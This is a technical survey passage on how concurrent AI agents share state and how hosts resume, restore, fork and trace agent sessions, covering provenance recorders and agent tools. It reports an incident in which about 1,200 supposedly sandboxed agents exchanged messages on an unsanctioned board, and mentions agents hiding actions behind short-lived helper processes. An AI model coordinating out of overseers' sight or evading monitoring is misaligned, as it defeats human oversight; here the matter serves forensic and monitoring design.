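CoAgent fixes an order among the agents when they start but lets them work at the same time, aiming for the result they would have produced by running one after another in that order. Each tool declares what it reads and writes, and registers a way to undo its writes. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the host notifies the later agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected actions. If writes happen in the wrong order, the host undoes and reapplies them itself.

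Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on. If only the second agent is notified, the first writes *x* = 4 and stops, and the second corrects *y* to 2 and stops.

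Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten tasks in which agents competed for the same state:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Token use compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| locks | 1.04 times | not stated |
| reject and start again | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. CoAgent's success rate was within 5% of running the agents one at a time. CoAgent's guarantee depends on the model that is notified of a change correctly judging whether the change matters, and an inexpensive model misjudged this in 5% of trials. CoAgent delays actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, until all earlier agents have committed.

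Theory is only starting to cover these problems. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) said that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (June 2026) proposed a formal model in which an agent first generates its planned writes and the system then applies them in a single step. In the task-list example, C's write arrives while E is still generating. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a machine-checked study named one such anomaly "stale generation".

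### What an agent has already read

When a thread reads a variable in shared memory, it gets the current value. An agent that reads a shared file through a tool gets a copy of the text in its context, and that copy stays the same if another agent later changes the file. A shared file affects an agent only when some of the file's content enters the agent's context.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) demonstrates this with another web shop. An agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the configuration file. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no.

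The Concord system records which file and lines each tool result came from, along with a hash of the file's contents that serves as a version number. When the file changes, Concord finds the affected results in every agent's context. It corrects the text in place if the change is small; otherwise, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to read the file again.

To test it, Liu and colleagues used 40 questions that an agent could answer from a set of documents. They put a false statement into the documents, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

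| Model | No help | Notice that the file changed | Agent must view the changes before answering | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

A notice alone helped only somewhat, because it left the false statement in the context and didn't require the agent to reread the file. Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than making the agent view the changes. But the test favours Concord, because every change went through an editing tool that it monitors. Concord would have to monitor the filesystem to catch edits by other programs.

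Correcting text in place makes the agent's actions harder to investigate later. If Concord changes 100 to 50 in the context, the transcript no longer shows why the agent refused free shipping an hour earlier. The host has to keep the original tool result and record the time of the correction.

### Several streams in one model cache

Agents can share state through a model cache, without reading a file or waiting for a message. In prefix caching, a request reuses the model's intermediate results from an earlier request. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting several copies of one model, called workers, read and extend a common cache at the same time.

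Each worker's view of the cache has three parts: a common history containing the task and all finished paragraphs, the other workers' unfinished paragraphs, and the worker's own unfinished paragraph. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the system moves that paragraph to the end of the common history. A label with the worker's name and a step number marks where each paragraph came from.

The workers see the same text in different orders, because each worker's own paragraph comes last in its view. Suppose the common part is 1,000 tokens long, worker 1 has written 30 tokens of its paragraph and worker 2 has written 40. Worker 2's text then starts after token 1,000 in worker 1's view, but after token 1,030 in worker 2's view. Recomputing the cache for each view would be slow.

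Rodionov and colleagues avoid this by using a property of how many models represent position. To decide how much an earlier token matters, the model compares a vector for the current token, the query *q*, with a vector for the earlier one, the key *k*. It first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. If *ρ*(*q*, *i*) is the query rotated for position *i*, then:

*ρ*(*q*, *i*) · *ρ*(*k*, *j*) = *ρ*(*q*, *i* − *j*) · *k*

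Because only the distance between the two tokens matters, the system can leave every stored key as it is and rotate the current query by a different amount for each part of the cache.

The models needed no extra training. A prompt describes the shared cache to the workers and suggests that they collaborate. After every thousand tokens, the system asks a random worker whether its work is redundant. On one graphics card, a 32-billion-parameter model took 417 seconds to generate 8,192 tokens with one worker, 228 seconds with two and 121 seconds with four.

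On 817 mathematics problems, two workers with a shared cache reached higher accuracy than one worker in the same number of sequential steps. They also produced about twice as much text, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation. Workers that solved the problems separately and then combined their attempts also improved on a single worker, but didn't outperform those with a shared cache. Sharing a cache was less reliable with small models and long contexts.

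This level most resembles threads created with CLONE_VM, since one worker's output is available to the others without a separate read. It is safer in one respect, because a thread can overwrite another thread's data, while a worker can only add to its own paragraph in the cache. Workers could still overwrite each other's changes to a shared file, but Rodionov and colleagues leave shared file systems to future work.

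In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) let a developer choose which parts of the cache each stream can read. In one example, one stream solves a problem while a second reads its text and writes a running summary for the user, which the first doesn't read. Clone can't set up one-way sharing like this, because its memory flag applies to both processes.

In a test on 34 system-monitoring tasks, a model had to find problems in a stream of logs. An ordinary agent that read the complete logs before answering got 61.8% right. The version with parallel streams got 55.9% right, but on average it answered after 55% of the log events and needed fewer than half as many sequential model steps.

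Yakushev and colleagues point out that when streams read each other while writing, the resulting cache doesn't match that of any sequential run. A transcript that puts the streams' text in a single order therefore can't show exactly what the model received. It would also have to record how much of the others' text each stream could read at each step.

Agents can share a cache without affecting each other. In *PolyKV* (2026), several agents start from one stored copy of a document's cache, but each then has its own cache. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes parallel streams that can't read each other's text until the main stream waits for them and combines their results. For these designs, it is enough to record where the streams split and joined.

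### Influence between siblings

Suppose C finds the database password and writes it in a notes file, and E later reads the file. The creation record has arrows from A to C and from A to E, but none from C to E. If C doesn't mention the password in its final message, A may never see it. An investigator who followed the arrows would have no reason to suspect E.

A log of reads and writes would show what happened:

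| Time | Agent | Action | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | C | writes | `notes.md`, version 4, with the password |
| 10:05 | E | reads | `notes.md`, version 4 |
| 10:09 | E | writes | `notes.md`, version 5, with advice about the login page |
| 10:12 | C | reads | `notes.md`, version 5 |

The record is clearer if it connects each agent's action to a particular version of the file. Both agents used the file, but E wouldn't have seen the password in it if E had read version 3. Information also went both ways, so arrows drawn directly between the agents would form a loop.

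Lyu and colleagues apply three such relations from database theory to agents. In a read-from relation, one agent reads what another wrote, as E did at 10:05. In a write-order relation, two agents write the same item one after the other. In an antidependency, an agent changes something that another has already read, as C did when it replaced the task list after E had read it, leaving E's copy out of date.

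A record of a message needs the sender, the recipient and the time it entered the recipient's context. The time of sending isn't enough, because in Karten and colleagues' system a message can wait until an inactive agent resumes, so a message that C sends on Monday might first affect E on Tuesday.

Shared notes can also lose their source. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse" among the ways such memory fails, and describes a store that records each entry's source, who may read it and which version is current. If E copied C's password into a new note without citing the old one, the store would correctly list E as the author, but an investigator would still need a record of what E had read earlier to trace the password to C.

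A host can log only the channels it monitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated in separate sandboxes, exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages.

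To find those exchanges, a host has to log what agents read and write through every tool, including shell commands and network requests. Creation records would not have shown them, nor would a log limited to the official message tool.

Even a complete log of reads shows only what information an agent received. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. An agent can also read something and never use it. The read at 10:05 is enough to make E a suspect in the password leak. But if E later made a bad change to the login page, the same log entry wouldn't show that C's notes caused it.

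## Resuming and restoring saved sessions

Fork, exec and clone all act on a running process, so none of them can pick up an ended process where it stopped. Agent hosts routinely resume conversations this way. The nearest Unix counterpart is a separate tool that saves processes to disk.

### Restoring a Unix process

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) saves a running Linux application as a set of files and can later create equivalent processes from them, on the same machine or another one. According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, the tool starts with one process, finds all its descendants and freezes them. It then saves their memory, processor registers, open descriptors and user identifiers. To restore the application, CRIU calls fork repeatedly, and each new copy of CRIU replaces its own contents with the saved state of one process. The restored processes therefore descend from CRIU,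 but their memory comes from the saved processes.

A restored process also needs its old PID, because other programs may have stored it, as a shell does for its background jobs. *CRIU and the PID dance* describes an extension to clone that lets the caller choose the new process's PID. If another process already has that number, the restore fails. CRIU's *When C/R fails* recommends restoring into a separate PID namespace, which has its own numbering. CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists the start time among the attributes that still change, so monitoring software that identifies a process by its PID and start time would treat the restored process as a new one.

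Open network connections are harder to restore, because both ends keep count of the bytes they have exchanged. As CRIU's *TCP connection* explains, a repair mode in the Linux kernel lets CRIU set these counts directly, without sending anything to the other end. Between the save and the restore, a filter drops incoming packets, because the kernel would otherwise reject them and the other end would close the connection. If the restored process has the same IP address as before, the only effect on the other end is a delay.

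By default, CRIU kills the application after saving it because, according to CRIU's *Final states*, an application that kept running might delete a file or close a connection that the saved copy needs. CRIU also checks that the files a process had open are still the same version, for instance by comparing their sizes.

### Four ways to return to a session

Agent software has four operations that a user might describe as "going back to a session":

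| Operation | What happens | Where the history continues | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| reconnect | a client attaches to an agent that is still running | at the current position | same |
| resume | a new agent instance loads the saved session | at the latest saved state | same |
| restore | the host returns the session, its files or both to an earlier checkpoint | at the checkpoint, without the later turns | usually the same |
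| fork from a checkpoint | a new branch starts at the checkpoint, and the original keeps its later turns | at the checkpoint | usually new |

Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol has two methods for returning to a session, both of which restore the agent's context. With `session/load`, the agent also sends the whole conversation to the client, so that an editor can display it. `session/resume`, which the protocol's maintainers declared stable on 22 April 2026, restores the context without sending the earlier messages. One reason for proposing it was that some agents can restore their context but can't send the old messages to a client.

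In version 2 of the protocol, `session/resume` does both jobs, and the client can use an optional field to ask for the old messages. The session may still be running, so the agent must report whether it is idle, working or waiting for the user. A log that contains only the method's name therefore doesn't show whether a client reconnected to a running agent or whether a new instance started.

Claude Code also uses one command, `claude --resume`, for both running and saved sessions. If the session is still running in the background, the command normally attaches the terminal to it. Otherwise, it loads the saved transcript into a new process. If the user asks for a different model or permission mode while the session is running, Claude Code will not attach to it. The user can stop the session first or resume a copy of it.

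LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of steps, saves a checkpoint after each round of steps. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes two ways to return to a checkpoint. A *replay* runs the later steps again, including calls to models and outside services, and may get different results. A *fork* changes the saved state before continuing. In both cases, the workflow pauses again for any human approval required after the checkpoint. The fork's new checkpoint branches off within the same LangGraph thread, whereas a Codex fork gets a new thread ID. A record must therefore include both the thread and the checkpoint to identify a LangGraph branch.

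In the Agent Client Protocol, "replay" means that the agent only sends old messages to the client and doesn't repeat any commands. This is much less risky than a replay in LangGraph, which can send an email twice.

A restore may also return only part of the agent's state to the checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. In Cline, a coding agent, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Hermes, another agent, restores the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B, which runs agents in cloud sandboxes, saves files and running processes together. It restores them into a new sandbox, and several sandboxes can start from the same snapshot.

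A partial restore can leave an agent's context inconsistent with its files. Suppose the web shop's agent fixes `search.py`, runs the tests and gets a pass. The user then restores the files to their state before the fix but keeps the conversation. The agent's context still contains the pass, but the fix is gone, so the agent may publish the faulty version without testing it.

### How L3M rewinds a session

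*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent host that keeps a session's later turns when the user goes back to an earlier one. Each agent has an append-only log of its messages, tool calls and results, and the host computes the model's context from this log.

Suppose the log has 80 records. The agent read the database password at record 55 and edited `search.py` at record 70, and the user now wants to go back to record 50:

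1. L3M appends record 81, a boundary that says the session has returned to record 50.
2. It restores the old contents of `search.py`, which it saved before the edit.
3. The next model call contains records 1 to 50 and the user's new message. Records 51 to 80 stay in the log, but the model no longer receives them.

The agent's current context doesn't contain the password, but an investigator can still see that an earlier one did. Each record has a timestamp, so the investigator can work out when the model started and stopped receiving the password. If the host had deleted records 51 to 80, this evidence would be gone.

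Eisenach and colleagues describe resume, rewind and fork as one mechanism, because L3M always computes the context by going through a sequence of records in order. It resumes an agent from the whole log, including any boundary records, and forks one by giving a new agent the records up to the fork point. The resulting context depends on the boundary records, so L3M still has to record that a rewind took place.

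L3M can rewind only the file changes it recorded. Before one of its file tools writes to a file, L3M stores the old contents in Git, and it can restore them until Git's clean-up removes them. It can't undo a web request, code the agent has pushed to another server, or the effects of a command that has already run.

### What can change under the same identifier

A saved conversation is easier to move than a saved process. Each request to the model can contain the complete history, so the host has no open connection to rebuild. But the agent also needs files, tools and permissions, which may have changed since the session stopped.

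| What may differ | What happens on resume |
|---|---|
| Host | Anthropic's SDK can load the conversation on another machine, but the developer has to transfer the project's files separately |
| Working directory | in the Agent Client Protocol, the client sends it again, and the agent may reject a different one; Claude Code uses the current directory if the session's own worktree no longer exists |
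| Tools | in version 2 of the protocol, the client sends its list of MCP servers again, and leaving it out means none |
| Model | Claude Code normally keeps the session's model; a Codex client can choose another |
| System prompt | if the client in the protocol leaves it out, the agent may use a stored prompt or its default |
| Credentials | the protocol advises agents not to save the ones for MCP servers, so the client supplies them again |
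| Files | the agent finds them as they are now |

Permissions can depend on how the user resumes a session. Claude Code normally restores the session's permission mode when the user gives its ID at the command line, but usually keeps the current mode when the user switches to it from inside another session. The agent might therefore ask before every command in one case and not in the other, even though the session ID and history are the same.

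A resumed session can also run under a different account. Anthropic's *Session storage* describes how a program can keep transcripts in shared storage and resume them on another machine. The SDK then copies the login credentials from the machine that resumes the session. If a colleague resumes Monday's web-shop session on Tuesday, the model calls run under the colleague's account, but the history still contains the first user's "yes" to deleting the old logs.

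Changes to files may be the hardest to notice. If someone changed `pool_size` from 50 to 5 overnight, the resumed context still contains the old value, as it would after another agent edited a shared file. Wu and colleagues found no system with a general way to recheck outside facts like this after a restore. CRIU does check the files a process had open, and refuses to continue if one fails.

A resumed session may also be missing background work. When Claude Code resumes a session after a crash, it doesn't repeat a tool call that the crash interrupted. If a background subagent ended with the old process, the resumed conversation includes a note that the subagent didn't finish.

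### One session on two hosts

Suppose the web-shop session has 100 entries when the user copies its file from a laptop to a server. Both machines then resume the session. The laptop adds 20 entries about the search page, and the server adds 15 about the checkout. The two histories now share a session ID and their first 100 entries, but neither agent has a record of what the other did afterwards. This is a conversation fork that nobody asked for and that isn't recorded anywhere.

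If both machines use shared storage instead, their entries end up in one stored transcript. Each agent loaded the conversation when it started, so its context lacks the other's later entries. This can also happen on a single machine. Anthropic warns that if a user resumes a session in two terminals without forking, the messages from both "interleave into one transcript". A reader could easily mistake them for the output of one inconsistent agent.

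Claude Code sometimes detects copies of a session's transcript on the same machine. If it searches other projects for a session ID and finds two transcripts with that ID, it reports that it can't find the session rather than pick one arbitrarily. It can't detect a copy on a different machine.

A unique *run identifier* would expose the fork. Each time a host starts or resumes a session, it generates a new identifier, adds it to every entry and records the last entry of the history it loaded:

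| Run | Host | Continues from | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r1` | laptop | – | 1–100 |
| `r2` | laptop | entry 100 | 20 |
| `r3` | server | entry 100 | 15 |

Runs `r2` and `r3` both continue from entry 100, so the history must have split there. Linking each entry to the one before it would also show a split, but rewinding a session can produce the same pattern. The run identifiers distinguish this split from a rewind, but only if someone combines the logs from both machines.

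A lock can prevent the split. A host must reserve the session before resuming it, and a second host must wait or explicitly fork the session. In the Agent Client Protocol, when a client tries to resume a session that is active on another connection, the agent may reject the attempt, end the session's activity on the other connection, or let the session be active on both.

L3M lets only one process at a time advance an agent, and uses a version check for writes to the log. If a second host loaded the same session, its next write would fail. L3M stores a record before carrying out the action the record authorises, so the failed write should stop the action too.

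These protections work only if both hosts use the same store, and copying the session file bypasses them. They also have to cover the conversation itself. Anthropic advises developers with shared storage to use a lock or a similar mechanism for a session's summary data, because simultaneous writes can conflict. This keeps the summary data correct but doesn't stop two agents from continuing the same conversation.

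### A payment sent twice

A restore can also repeat actions outside the host. Suppose the web shop's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $500:

1. The user approves the payment, and the host saves a checkpoint. In it, the invoice is approved but unpaid.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank transfers $500.
3. The host crashes before it saves the bank's answer.
4. The host restarts and restores the checkpoint.
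5. The agent finds an approved, unpaid invoice and sends the payment. The supplier now has $1,000.

The restore worked correctly, because the invoice was unpaid when the host saved the checkpoint. However, the restore did not roll back the bank's records.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the client sends with a request. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't transfer the money again. Whether this helps after a restore depends on where the key comes from:

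| Source of the key | Key after the restore | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| generated at random before the checkpoint and saved in it | same | one |
| computed from the invoice number | same | one |
| generated at random after the checkpoint | new | two |

In the last case, the bank receives two valid requests with different keys and can't tell that they are for the same payment. A key computed from the invoice number avoids this but can block a legitimate payment, such as a second instalment on the same invoice. A key computed from the particular payment the user approved is better. Services may also delete old keys, so a key may no longer protect a session restored weeks later.

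Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated keys. The agent generated a new key and paid twice in all ten trials with a restore, but never paid twice in ten trials without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show what happens when a restore goes back to that point, but not how often this happens in practice.

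They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of tool calls with repeated or leftover effects in all of them. Not all of these came from restores, but none of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph. Their workflow sent the payment and fetched the receipt in one step, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after a step is complete. Putting the payment in its own step would make the checkpoint come sooner, but the host could still crash between the transfer and the save. They also tested five systems on recordings of each of 347 benchmark tasks. They found that recovery failures were common and that the typical failures differed between systems.

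If a host restores a checkpoint saved before an agent used a single-use approval, the agent also regains the approval and has no record of having used it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

An agent can also lose its record of an action whose effects persist. For example, an agent might ask a cloud service for an access key just before a crash. After the restore, it asks again and gets a different key. The first key remains valid, but the agent has no record of it and will never cancel it.

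Claude Code's rule of not repeating an interrupted tool call avoids automatic double payments, but if the crash came before the request reached the bank, the supplier doesn't get paid. The transcript looks the same whether or not the request arrived, so the agent or the user has to check with the bank. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that someone can later find wrong actions and compensate for them. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey provide any way to roll back an agent's state.

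Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the state that a restore can change. After a restore, a small model compares each new call with this log. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the software returns the recorded answer and sends nothing to the bank. If the recipient or the amount is different, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The researchers haven't implemented this yet and acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call.

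The proposal depends on distinguishing a restore from a fork, even when both start from the same checkpoint. An agent restored after a crash should reuse the saved key, because it is trying to complete the same payment. If the user forks from the checkpoint to pay a different supplier, the new branch needs a new key. If it used the old one, the bank might return the first payment's result without paying the second supplier.

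## What provenance systems and agent tools record

Software can treat a restore and a fork differently only if there is a record of which one happened. Such records have a longer history in operating systems than in agent software. Since at least 2006, researchers have built tools that capture *provenance*, the history of how a piece of data was produced and by what.

### How recorders treat fork, clone and exec

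A provenance recorder observes system calls and turns them into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and the edges are events such as reads, writes and process creation. SPADE and CamFlow are two such recorders for Linux.

SPADE can build its graph from the log of system calls that Linux's audit system keeps. According to SPADE's *System calls underlying CDM events*, a fork becomes an event named EVENT_FORK, while a clone becomes either EVENT_FORK or EVENT_CLONE. These two names can't distinguish every combination of clone's flags, so they don't show, for instance, whether the child shares its parent's working directory. Calls that change a process's user or group produce a separate event, EVENT_CHANGE_PRINCIPAL, which keeps permission changes apart from parentage. SPADE's graph also has a node type called "Agent", which *Audit provenance*, another page of its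 documentation, defines by user and group identifiers, so the term doesn't refer to AI agents.

CamFlow runs inside the kernel. According to *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), it records all interactions between processes and kernel objects such as files and sockets. It also records network packets, so that someone can follow data between machines. Each node in its graph is one version of an object. In an example log, version 15 of a process writes version 11 of a pipe, and version 16 of the process then reads it. Without separate versions, the arrows between the process and the pipe would form a loop.

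Exec is harder to represent in a graph because the process keeps its PID but runs a different program. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026), a recorder for AI agents, adds a new node when a process calls exec and connects the old node to it with a "version edge". The graph then shows one process that has run two programs.

Suppose a shell forks a child, which executes `sort` and writes `sorted.txt`:

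| Step | CamFlow | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| the shell forks | a node for the child, connected to the shell's | a node for the child, connected to the shell's |
| the child executes `sort` | a new version of the child | a new node for the child, with a version edge from the old one |
| `sort` writes the file | a new version of the file, connected to the child's current version | an edge from the child's new node to the file |

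The exec entry for CamFlow is an inference from its general rule. When the node compression setting is off, CamFlow creates a new version of an object whenever that object receives information. Exec loads a program file into the process, so it should create a new version of the process. When compression is on, CamFlow creates a new version only to avoid a loop, so a reader can't assume that each new version of a process represents an exec.

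CamFlow lists threads among the objects that have nodes, whereas Agent-Warden treats all the threads of a process as one.

Such differences are common. *ProvMark* (Chan, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) compared SPADE, CamFlow and a third recorder, OPUS. It compiled each test program twice, with and without one system call, and recorded both versions. Whatever appeared in only one of the two graphs was the recorder's representation of that call. Each recorder represented renaming a file with a different graph structure.

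They also differed in whether they recorded failed calls. When a user without the necessary rights tried to overwrite the system's password file, OPUS recorded the attempt and its error code. CamFlow recorded nothing, and neither did SPADE in its default configuration. An investigator therefore couldn't rule out an attempt just because SPADE's graph didn't show one.

### What the kernel can see of an agent

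Agent-Warden gives every process and file a mark of 1 if it is connected to the monitored agent and 0 if it isn't. A child inherits its parent's mark, and exec leaves the mark unchanged. A process with mark 1 passes it to any file it writes, and a file with mark 1 passes it to any process that reads it. When a child with mark 1 exits, its parent's mark becomes 1 too. If *τᵢ* is the source's mark and *τⱼ* is the recipient's, the recipient's new mark is *τᵢ* ∨ *τⱼ*, so a mark of 1 never returns to 0.

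In the web-shop example, suppose subagent C writes the database password in `notes.md`, and a scheduled script that no agent started publishes the project's notes overnight. C's transcript ends with the write, and the script isn't in the agent's process tree. Agent-Warden would connect the write to the script through the file. In a similar staged test, the application's own trace was missing a chain from one process to another, and Agent-Warden reconstructed it. Monitoring added 0.2 to 3.5% to total running time on the tasks Cui and colleagues measured.

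The rule for exiting children marks the parent even if the child passed nothing back. This overmarking is deliberate, because otherwise an agent could hide an action behind a helper process that ends within milliseconds.

A kernel record identifies processes, however, and several agents can share a process. If A, C and E run in the same host process, the record can show that this process wrote `notes.md` but not which agent requested the write. Operations on conversations are even less visible. At the kernel level, a conversation fork may be just a program reading one file and writing another, and compaction just a change in the program's memory. *ExecWeave* (2026), a paper on tracing agent software, therefore argues for recording both the agent and the process, without assuming that one determines the other.

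The recorder's configuration can also hide a channel. CamFlow's sample configuration leaves out nodes of type `envp`, which appear to represent a process's environment variables. Quine's agents carry notes across exec in these variables, so a graph recorded with that configuration would show the exec but not the notes.

### The relations in W3C PROV

*PROV DM*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a general data model for provenance. It has three main kinds of node. An *entity* is a piece of data or another thing, an *activity* is something that happens over time, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. In agent software, each state of a session's history could be an entity, and each run of an agent instance could be an activity. The user, the main agent and a subagent could all be agents in PROV's sense.

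Six of PROV's relations are relevant to lineage:

| Relation | What it connects | Agent operation it could record |
|---|---|---|
| `wasInformedBy` | an activity with another whose output it used | the main agent reads a subagent's result |
| `wasStartedBy` | an activity with the entity that triggered it and, optionally, the activity that produced the trigger | a task prompt starts a fresh subagent |
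| `wasDerivedFrom` | an entity with an earlier one that it came from | a conversation fork copies a history |
| `wasRevisionOf` | an entity with an earlier version of it | compaction shortens a context, or a commit updates a file |
| `specializationOf` | a specific description of a thing with a more general one | Monday's state of a session is one state of that session |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | an agent with the agent it works for, which keeps some responsibility | a subagent works for the main agent |

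These relations can distinguish the three arrows that look identical in the web-shop family tree. Forked session B's history derives from A's, but B works on behalf of the user, not of A. Subagent C starts from a task prompt and works on behalf of A. When D resumes Monday's session, the histories before and after the resumption are both specialisations of the same session.

Several agent operations still have no exact match in PROV. `wasDerivedFrom` applies both to a history that copies the first 40 items of another and to a summary of those items. It also doesn't record the fork point, so the host would have to add it as an attribute or create a separate entity for the 40 items.

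For a resumed session, `wasInformedBy` could connect Tuesday's run to Monday's, but the same relation would apply if Tuesday's agent had only read Monday's notes. Similarly, after a restore, the host could record the new context as derived from the old checkpoint, but this would look like a fork unless the record also showed that the session had kept its identifier.

Shared files are easier to record because PROV's basic relations `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` can connect each read or write to a particular version of the file. A shared model cache is impractical to record this way. In Hogwild! Inference, workers can read each other's text as it is being written, so an exact record might need a new entity for every token.

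PROV lets developers add their own types, and CamFlow uses this to record the link between two versions of a process as `wasInformedBy` with the type `version_activity`. Without the type, a reader couldn't tell whether the link joined two versions of one process or two different processes. Chan and colleagues note that PROV supplies a vocabulary but doesn't specify how to record what an operating system does. It doesn't specify this for agent hosts either, so two hosts could use PROV correctly and still record the same fork differently.

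### PROV-AGENT and general tracing formats

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to scientific work that involves AI agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several control settings, a scoring program rates them, and a language model chooses one. Each choice is part of the input for the next layer, so one error can affect the rest of the print.

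PROV-AGENT records every prompt and response, the model's name and settings, and the data each tool used. It links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. If layer 50 is faulty, a researcher can trace the choice back to its prompt and from there to sensor data or an earlier choice. In the web-shop example, the same records would show which model calls had the database password in their prompts.

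The extension adds no relation to record how one AI agent came from another. Developers could use PROV's own relations for this, but the implementation that Souza and colleagues describe stores only an agent's ID and name. It creates the agent's node when the agent's tool server starts. If two forks of a conversation used the same server, they could therefore appear in the graph as one agent.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software, records timed operations called spans. A span has at most one parent, but it can also link to other spans, including those in other traces. Subagent C's run could be a child of the span for A's tool call, and Tuesday's resumed run could begin a new trace with a link to Monday's. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add identifiers for agents and conversations, so a reader can group spans by either one.

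Links can have attributes, so a host could label one "fork" and another "resume". Such labels work only if the programs that write and read them use the same names. Chan and colleagues found that a SPADE filter meant to combine repeated reads and writes did nothing because its property names didn't match the ones SPADE produced.

LangGraph links each checkpoint to a parent checkpoint. If two checkpoints have the same parent, the history branched at that parent. The link alone doesn't show whether the branch came from a replay or a fork.

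### Fields in Claude and Codex

In Anthropic's SDK, each message from a subagent has a `parent_tool_use_id` field, which identifies the tool call that started the subagent. That call contains the task prompt and may contain a `subagent_type`, which is `fork` for a forked subagent. The link is the same for fresh and forked subagents, but an investigator can use it to find the call and tell them apart by `subagent_type`.

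Recent versions of the TypeScript SDK also add an `agent_id` to each message a subagent produces. The ID stays the same when someone resumes the subagent so, like a session ID, it doesn't identify a particular run.

A renamed tool can also mislead an investigator. Claude Code's tool for starting subagents now appears as "Agent" in tool calls, but it appeared as "Task" before version 2.1.63, so a search for "Agent" would find none of the subagents in an older log.

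Codex records forks separately from agents starting other agents. A forked thread can have a `forkedFromId`, which identifies its source thread. OpenAI says Codex returns this field "when available", so a thread without it may still be a fork. A thread spawned by another agent can have the source category `subAgentThreadSpawn`. *Codex.Subagents*, the documentation of an Elixir library, describes functions that read the parent thread's ID from this source data. A forked subagent could in principle have both kinds of link.

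Codex records subagents, but the request that lists threads omits them by default. It returns only interactive threads from the command line and the VS Code editor unless a client asks for other sources. An investigator who used the default might conclude that there had been no subagents.

Codex records a compaction as a `contextCompaction` item in the thread and a rollback as a marker in the thread's log. Resuming a thread doesn't change the log file's modification time until a new turn begins, so Codex presumably doesn't log the resume itself.

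A client can also copy text between threads without forking. The `thread/inject_items` request appends ready-made items to a thread's history, and later model calls include them. OpenAI's example adds a message with the assistant role that the assistant didn't write in that thread, and it has no field for the message's source. If a client copied A's message with the password into another thread this way, the copied item wouldn't identify A's thread as its source.

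### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental runtime that treats each agent as a process with its own identifier, memory, working directory, permissions and children. Unlike the products above, it has explicit process states for spawn, fork, exec and resume. It also has separate operations to restore a checkpoint, fork from one and "commit" one. Committing publishes the checkpoint as a reusable image for starting new agents. An agent uses the runtime's Git tools to apply a branch's file changes to the original.

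Agent libOS also records how the runtime assembled the context for each model call. The record lists stored objects, such as notes and documents, and states whether the runtime included or omitted each one and why. It also shows whether the runtime kept the object's text verbatim, compacted it or cut it short. If the web shop's configuration file were such an object, the records might show:

| Model call | Configuration file | Reason or treatment |
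|---|---|---|
| 40 | included | verbatim |
| 41 | included | compacted |
| 42 | omitted | not enough room in the token budget |

An investigator could tell that the model had the complete file, and therefore the password, at call 40, but couldn't tell from the word "compacted" whether the model still had it at call 41. The records contain hashes and sizes but not the text, and the contents of most objects are lost when the runtime restarts. An investigator might therefore know which version of a file the model received without being able to read it.

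Agent libOS connects model calls, tool calls, permission decisions, human approvals and external effects with typed links. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a payment reached the bank, the runtime records the outcome as "unknown" and doesn't send the payment again. This record is more informative than a transcript that looks the same whether or not the payment reached the bank.

Zhang presents the links as structural relations and doesn't claim that they prove semantic causation. A link can show which model call a tool call came from, but not which sentence in the context led the model to make it. Even a complete set of links doesn't imply that the model reasoned correctly or that the action was safe.

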